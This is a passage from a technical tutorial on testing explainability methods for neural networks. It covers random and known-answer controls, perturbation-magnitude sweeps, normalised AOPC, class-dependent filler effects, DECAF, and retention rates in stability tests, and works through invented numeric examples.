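| Change in the model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Change in the explanation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The correlation looks good over all six distortions, at 0.83, but it is −0.5 over the three small ones. A tester who included more small distortions would rate the explainer lower, even with the same thresholds.

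Comparing only the sizes of the changes would also miss an explanation that is consistently wrong. For the model $3x_1 + x_2$, an attribution that swaps the two weights gives (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), but it changes by the same amount as the correct gradient whenever the weights change. The tester needs a case with a known answer to catch this error.

### Controls with a known answer

The simplest check uses a model that the tester writes by hand. Suppose the input has 100 features, all equal to 1, and the output is the average of ten of them. The tester sets features to zero in different orders and records the drop in output.

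| Order of removal | 1 feature removed | 10 removed | 90 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten that matter first | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random order, on average | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The ten that matter last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the smallest size, the correct order beats the random one by only 0.09, a gap that ordinary variation could hide in a real network. The gap is widest at the medium size and nearly gone at the largest. Once all 100 features are zero, every order gives the same input, so any remaining difference comes from a mistake in the code.

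**Random attributions.** On a trained network, a random order should follow the middle row, with almost no drop for small removals, a modest drop for medium ones, and the same drop as every other order at the end. If removing a random 10% already destroys the prediction, the perturbation is causing the drop. If an attribution can't beat the random order at any size, either the attribution is poor or the test can't distinguish good attributions from bad ones, and the random control alone isn't enough to determine which.

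One random order is not enough, because a single draw could easily make a mediocre attribution look impressive. In the example, about a third of random sets of ten features contain none of the ten that matter. Basu and Chakraborty, in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with matched random ones in a randomisation test. They report how often the explanation does better than the random ones, with a confidence interval, and repeat the test with several ways of altering the text. Hsieh and colleagues instead used random attributions to check that removing features from the top of the ranking gave the same accuracy as removing them from the bottom.

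The random attribution has to perturb the input as much as the real one, and this is easy to get wrong with some metrics. In "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the attribution scores determine the probability of keeping each word. Suppose this probability averages 0.6 under one method and 0.3 under another for a 100-word review. The first method keeps about 60 words and the second about 30, so the first may preserve the prediction better just because it keeps more of the review. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this flaw and corrects it by making the expected share of words kept the same for every method.

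Random attributions can expose faults in a stability test. If the tester draws a new random map for every input, the explanation should look badly unstable at every perturbation size, even zero. If the tester reuses one random map for every input, the explanation should look perfectly stable, like any constant explanation. Any other result means the test is faulty.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of explanation methods that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measures how much the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Hedström and colleagues note that several groups have since found confounding factors in this test, so its results should be interpreted with care.

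The tester can use the same idea to check a metric, by computing an attribution on the randomised network and scoring it on the trained one. If the weights have changed only slightly, the attribution should score almost as well as one from the trained network. Its score should fall with moderate changes, and with fully random weights it should be close to a random attribution's score. This pattern holds best at medium removal fractions, where the scores of good and random attributions differ most.

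If an explanation of a network with fully random weights still scores well above a random explanation, the score depends on something other than what the network learned. In MNIST, for example, background pixels have a value of zero, so the gradient multiplied by the input highlights only the digit, even in an untrained network. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero then scores this map above a random one, because most of the pixels that a random order deletes early are already zero.

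Some testers generate synthetic data in which they know which features determine the label, but the network may learn to use other features, as probably happened with the 12 uninformative features in Hooker's demonstration. Hedström and colleagues warn that only perfect knowledge of the model gives a truly correct explanation. It is safer to write the model by hand, or to confirm which features a trained model uses by changing them one at a time.

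The correct answer may still depend on the perturbation size. In the earlier example of $\min(x, 1)$, a working infidelity test should rank the gradient above the average slope for small perturbations and reverse that ranking near $d = 4/3$. If it ranks the average slope higher at every size, it isn't responding to the local slope.

### Responding to damage

A metric could score well on MetaQuantus while ignoring the explanation and returning only the model's confidence in the original class. After a minor change, all explanation methods would still tie, so their ranking would stay fixed as long as ties were always broken the same way. After a disruptive change, the confidence would nearly always fall. Three of the four MetaQuantus numbers would therefore be close to 1, and the overall score would be about 0.75 even if the fourth were zero. The best of the ten real metrics averaged 0.698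 on ImageNet. The two useless metrics that Hedström and colleagues invented did not reveal this weakness because neither depended on the model or the image.

A random attribution gets the same confidence score as a real one, which shows that the confidence metric cannot tell them apart. Random attributions are a weaker control when the damage depends on the attribution's shape, because random pixels are scattered and a GradCAM map is compact. GradCAM could then differ from the random control at every perturbation size for reasons unrelated to what the network uses. A fairer control, such as the GradCAM map of a different photograph, keeps the compact shape and removes only the match with the image.

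Testing on the handwritten model can't reveal this kind of damage, because the model only averages ten numbers and would process a half-empty input as correctly as a full one. A trained image classifier may mistake a half-empty image for a crossword puzzle, but the tester has no list of the features that matter to it. A test can therefore pass on the handwritten model, where the right answer is known, and still measure mostly damage on the network that people want explained.

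## How should a sweep over magnitudes be read?

A magnitude sweep repeats one test at several perturbation magnitudes, so it produces a curve instead of a single number. Many papers then average the curve into one number, such as an AOPC, but very different curves can have the same average.

### A tie that depends on the range

In this invented example, a tester removes 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the pixels in a set of photographs. The tester does this in the order given by attribution method A, in the order given by method B, and in a random order as a control. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the original class.

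| Order of removal | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.4375 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.4375 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.2675 |

A and B tie only over this range. A wins by 0.383 to 0.300 if the tester stops at 20%, while B wins by 0.700 to 0.525 if the tester keeps only the 20% and 50% results. The tie also depends on the spacing of the fractions. Three of the four are at or below 20%, so a plain average gives most of the weight to small removals. If the tester instead joins the points with straight lines, starting from no drop at 0%, and averages the curve's height, B wins by 0.52 to 0.45. This is because the stretch from 20% to 50% makes up 60% of the axis.

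The curves are more useful than any of these averages because they show that A is better at finding a few pixels whose removal matters immediately, while B is better at finding a larger group that matters together. Someone who will check only the top few features should prefer A.

Subtracting the random control shows how much of each drop depends on the attribution:

| | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
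| A minus random | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| B minus random | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

This subtracts the same amount from both methods, so it can't break the tie, but it changes how the 50% column looks. B's drop of 0.85 is the largest in the first table, yet random removal does almost as much damage. A does less damage than random removal at 50%. The half of the pixels that A ranks highest may include some that count against the class, or they may form one compact region, while the randomly removed pixels are scattered across the whole picture. A control with the same shape as A's map would help distinguish these explanations.

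The tester should also mark where the altered inputs leave the training distribution. A reasonable place is the first fraction at which most of them fail the nearest-neighbour distance check. Beyond that point, a drop may come more from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model than from lost information. Each curve needs its own mark, because scattered removals may leave the distribution at a smaller fraction than compact ones. A large drop in the control is a warning sign but can't replace this check, because removing a random half of the pixels also destroys real information.

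These precautions don't help much if the tester chooses the range after seeing the results. A's developer could stop at 20% and B's at 50%, and both papers would look normal. Testers can prevent this by writing down the fractions, filler, control and averaging method before seeing any results.

### Choosing settings to pick the winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues, whose digit experiment showed that changing the filler can reorder attribution methods, also deliberately searched for the settings that most favoured a chosen method over two others. For each dataset, they considered 18 ordinary combinations: three step sizes, three fillers, and attributions with or without normalisation. The table shows the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, where lower scores are better.

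| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method wins when the settings are chosen to favour it, although Kernel SHAP's lead over Saliency is then only 0.40, measured on 500 images. On ImageNet, however, Saliency stayed first whichever method the search favoured, though its lead over Kernel SHAP could shrink from 3.79 to 0.45.

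Their remedy is to rank the methods under every setting on the list and average the ranks. This stops a tester from picking the single setting that favors one method, though Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the tester can still pick a list that favors it. In the invented sweep, A ranks first at 5% and 10% and B at 20% and 50%, so their average ranks tie too. Adding a test at 30% would probably put B ahead, and adding one at 2% would probably put A ahead. Averaging ranks also combines tests of different properties, since attributions that measure slopes score better with some fillers and those that measure contributions score better with others.

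Their published ranks need checking as well. LRP has an average rank score of 0.26 on ImageNet, with a reported spread of zero. With three methods, the score under any one setting can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, so the average can be 0.26 only if the rank varied across settings.

### Why areas are not comparable across models

Fixing the settings makes it fairer to compare methods on one model, but comparing models raises another problem. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate it with small models whose correct explanations are obvious. Two of them are linear:

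$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

When every feature is 1, both models output 1. Setting features to zero in the correct order lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, which averages 0.75. The same procedure lowers the output of $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

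Interactions between features also change the score. Suppose a model gives 0.7 points if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, and 0.3 points if either $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. Removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ remains, so even the best order lowers the output by only 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. If the model instead requires both features in each pair, the best order lowers it by 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can achieve. (This version of AOPC leaves out the unaltered input, which always contributes zero.)

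| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread over several features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one dominant feature | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either feature in a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features in a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

An AOPC of 0.65 would be slightly better than halfway for the two linear models, impossible for the "either" model, and the worst possible score for the "both" model. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between its limits:

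$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

(The formula in their main text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but their algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest.)

The limits also vary widely between real models. On the same short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the upper limit for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

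For short texts, Edin and colleagues found the limits by trying every order of removal. Longer texts have too many orders to try, so they used beam search, which builds each order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News models needed 1,000. Even with five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

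They then compared the rankings before and after rescaling, using twelve language models and eight attribution methods. A correlation of 1 in the table means the rankings stayed the same. "Most first" and "least first" refer to the order in which they removed the words.

| Dataset | Models, most first | Models, least first | Methods, most first | Methods, least first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
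| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rescaling usually reordered the models more than the methods, though not for least-first removal on SNLI. It can't reorder the methods for a single text and model, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides the results by the same number. The small changes in the method rankings come from averaging over texts, since a text whose limits are close together counts for more after rescaling.

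Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling for any comparison between models, and they list eleven published studies that compared raw areas. One of these, by Hase's team, compared standard language models with models also trained on shortened texts.

However, rescaling does not remove the effect of strange inputs. The upper limit comes from searching for the most damaging order, and Hase's team found that such searches can exploit a model's erratic responses to incomplete text. If mask tokens easily confuse a model, its upper limit may be high for that reason alone, which will make a good attribution look mediocre.

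### Four shapes and their rival causes

A curve's shape contains information that its area loses, but the same shape can come from the model, the attribution or the perturbation.

| Shape | Cause in the model or attribution | Cause in the perturbation or the averaging | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The removed features don't matter, or others duplicate them | The filler is too weak, or it resembles evidence for the original class | Try a stronger filler and remove features in groups |
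| Gradual | Many features each contribute a little | The inputs become steadily stranger, or the average hides sudden drops | Plot individual inputs |
| Threshold | Backup features run out, or the attribution ranks the decisive ones late | The inputs suddenly become unfamiliar to the model | Change the order of removal and mark where inputs leave the distribution |
| Non-monotonic (falls, then rises) | Some of the removed features counted against the class | The filler adds evidence for the class | Change the filler, and show the model an input that is all filler |

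The "either" model has a threshold because of its backup features. Removing $x_1$ doesn't change its output, but then removing $x_2$ as well lowers it by 0.7. A tester who stopped after removing one feature would see a flat curve and might conclude that neither feature mattered.

Averaging curves across inputs can hide thresholds. Suppose the class probability for each of 100 photographs drops suddenly from 0.9 to 0.1, at points spread evenly between 0% and 50% removal. The average curve over that range is nearly a straight line, even though the probability didn't fall gradually for any photograph. Plotting a few dozen individual curves behind the average would show the sudden drops.

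The S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities can create a threshold that is absent from the raw scores. If a two-class model's raw score falls steadily from 6 to −6, the probability stays above 0.95 for the first quarter of the fall, then drops below 0.05 by the end of the third. Plotting the raw score as well shows whether the threshold comes from this conversion.

### Curves from flood maps

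Several of these shapes appear in a benchmark by Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. Their network marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. To explain a prediction, they altered one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell in the rest of the predicted flood. They tried three patch widths (about 8, 32 and 128 pixels) and five rules for replacing the pixels in a patch.

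Larger patches received higher scores, which is unsurprising because the largest covered a sixteenth of the image. They also covered rivers and their banks together, so the tester couldn't tell which had mattered. Small patches gave more precise maps, but their effects were weaker and the maps took longer to compute.

Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test on the maps from each replacement rule. Random noise failed as a filler because the network classified noisy land as water, so they replaced water with the image's average land value and land with its average water value. This filler adds evidence for the opposite class as well as removing evidence for the original one.

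They scored the overlap between predicted and real water, where 1 is perfect. For maps made by replacing patches with the lowest value in the image, the overlap stayed near 0.8 until about 60% removal in the scenes with the most water, and until 85–95% in two groups of scenes with less water. It then fell sharply, sometimes to 0.2. The maps ranked land above water, so the test removed the land first and the overlap fell once it reached the water. A reader could mistake this fall for a tipping point in the network.

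Maps made with the average land value gave different curves. In one group of scenes with a lot of water, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removal and then levelled off. In scenes with only tiny spots of water, it fell within the first 10%, stayed low, and rose again near the end. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute the rise to removing land that had misled the network. The filler could also be responsible. By then it has surrounded the spots with water-like values, which may raise the predicted probability of water inside them.

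They conclude that explanations that put water first match the network's reasoning better, but the test itself makes this result likely. According to their formula, the overlap counts only pixels inside the original predicted flood. Replacing water there with land values lowers the score directly, while replacing land elsewhere can lower it only through its influence on those pixels. The maps exclude the altered patch and measure only its influence on other pixels. A map could therefore be right about how land influences the prediction and still do badly in the deletion test.

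Even an early drop can be misleading. Schlegel and Hänsch found that shuffling the pixels within each patch produced maps that scored well on scenes with narrow rivers or scattered water. But shuffling a patch that contains both land and water destroys the border between them, so the high scores may reflect the loss of the border rather than the loss of water. They acknowledge that their deletion test can't distinguish between the two.

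The curves for each group are also less certain than they look. The deletion test used 44 images in five groups, an average of about nine per group. Schlegel and Hänsch identified the groups by eye on a two-dimensional plot, based partly on the relevance scores themselves.

### When only one class responds

It is hard to remove evidence for water using noise that resembles water. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) suspect that a similar problem affects classifiers of time series, such as sensor recordings. If a network has learned to associate the value used to replace points with class 0, replacing points in a class 0 recording may not change the prediction, no matter how good the attribution is.

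They tested two networks, four datasets and five attribution methods, replacing up to 50% of each series in steps of 2%. Their degradation score is the average gap between the curves for removing the least relevant points first and removing the most relevant points first. A positive score means the attribution's top-ranked points mattered more than its bottom-ranked ones. On FordB, a dataset with two classes, class 1 responded strongly to several fillers, while nearly all the scores for class 0 were close to zero.

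To penalise such gaps, they subtract half the difference between the two classes' average scores:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|.$$

If the sample has equal numbers from each class, the class-adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. On FordA, a similar dataset, occlusion scored 0.205 on one network with zeros as the filler, but its class-adjusted score was −0.001. The class scores must therefore have been about 0 and 0.41, so the average came entirely from one class.

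Baer and colleagues also find that the fillers with the best average scores often have the largest class gaps. Part of this is arithmetic, because if one class's score stays at zero, the average and the penalty are both half of the other class's score and rise together. The finding is still a good reason to plot a separate curve for each class, particularly when one class is much more common than the other.

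They also varied the amplitude by filling with constants from −2 to 2, on data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For occlusion on FordB, one network's class-adjusted score was −0.076 with a filler of −1, 0.015 with 0, 0.039 with 0.5, and 0.005 with 2. The score peaked at a moderate value instead of rising with the size of the change. Fillers of −1 and +1 are equally far from the mean but gave scores of −0.076 and 0.028, so an amplitude sweep should cover both directions. Giving the network a series made only of filler would also show which class it predicts for each value.

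### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A sweep can also show whether the response at intermediate magnitudes agrees with the final result. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the same dog on grass and on sand. Both versions start as the same uninformative image, for example a blurred one, and the tester gradually reveals them. At each stage, the tester records the difference between the model's scores for the two versions.

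DECAF sorts these differences by comparing them with the final difference, when both images are complete:

- **Evidence** is a difference in the same direction as the final one.
- **Contradiction** is a difference in the opposite direction.
- **Fragility** is any difference along the way when the final difference is negligible.

The three parts add up to the average size of the difference. In the invented example below, that average is 0.20 for every pair.

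| Differences at four stages | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

In a controlled experiment, Lei You trained 30 models in which changing a wall's colour preserved, removed or reversed the effect of an object's colour. Contradiction correlated at 0.961 with how often the models' labels swapped, while total response correlated at −0.036.

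Another experiment used 72 image classifiers and photographs whose backgrounds had been changed. In 8,289 comparisons of cases with nearly equal total responses, the largest DECAF component matched a behaviour observed in separate tests 96.4% of the time. The total response alone did so 35.0% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because it contains no information about which of the three behaviours to choose. The final difference is a stronger baseline, and it was slightly better than DECAF's evidence score at identifying cases where the model relied on the background, although the definition of those cases also used the final prediction.

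One of the fragility results is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Among pairs with a negligible final difference, fragility reportedly scored 0.878 at identifying those sensitive to other background changes, while the total response scored 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. But for each of these pairs, fragility equals the total response, so the two should rank the pairs identically. Different cut-offs for "negligible" or different sets of pairs could explain the gap.

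The most useful comparison for reading sweeps used two paths between the same start and end images. On one path, the whole image changed gradually from blurred to sharp, which is close to an amplitude sweep. On the other, sharp patches appeared one after another, which is close to a sweep over the removal fraction. The patches raised both total response and contradiction by a factor of about 1.8 and more than quadrupled fragility, but evidence hardly changed. Model rankings by total response differed greatly between the two paths (correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two types of background change), while rankings by evidence were much more consistent (0.86 and 0.77).

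Lei You notes that high fragility could come from unrealistic inputs, uncertainty near a decision boundary, or poor calibration, so a high value alone does not identify the cause. Fragility also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.02, a pair with a final difference of 0.021 has no fragility, while a pair at 0.019 is counted entirely as fragility.

DECAF can also produce attributions by comparing the complete input with a version that lacks one feature. Including the intermediate stages helped more when the evaluation and the attribution used different perturbations. When both used the same deletion, a nine-stage sweep improved the average correlation with the measured effects by only 0.007 over the final difference alone. The improvement was 0.083 on artificial bird images, where the evaluation altered the parts in a different way.

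### Stability sweeps need a second curve

When a stability sweep uses the prediction filter, a different set of inputs survives at each magnitude, because larger changes alter more predictions.

In this invented example, a tester rotates a set of photographs and scores the stability of their explanations from 0 to 1. Every photograph that passes the filter at one angle also passes at the smaller angles.

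| | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rate | 98% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Stability of all photographs that pass at this angle | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Stability of the 30% that pass at every angle | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The last row shows that the explanations become steadily less stable as rotation increases, although the middle row suggests that rotation hardly affects them. The 0.82 at 15 degrees describes fewer than a third of the photographs, which a reader can't tell from the score alone, so the retention rate belongs next to the stability score at every magnitude.

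The last row leaves out 70% of the photographs. Comparing neighbouring angles keeps more of them. For example, 90% pass at both 2 and 5 degrees, and 60% pass at both 5 and 10.

With random noise, the surviving groups may not be nested. A photograph can fail at a low noise level and pass at a higher one because the second random pattern happened to be less harmful. Using the same pattern at every level and changing only its strength reduces this problem.
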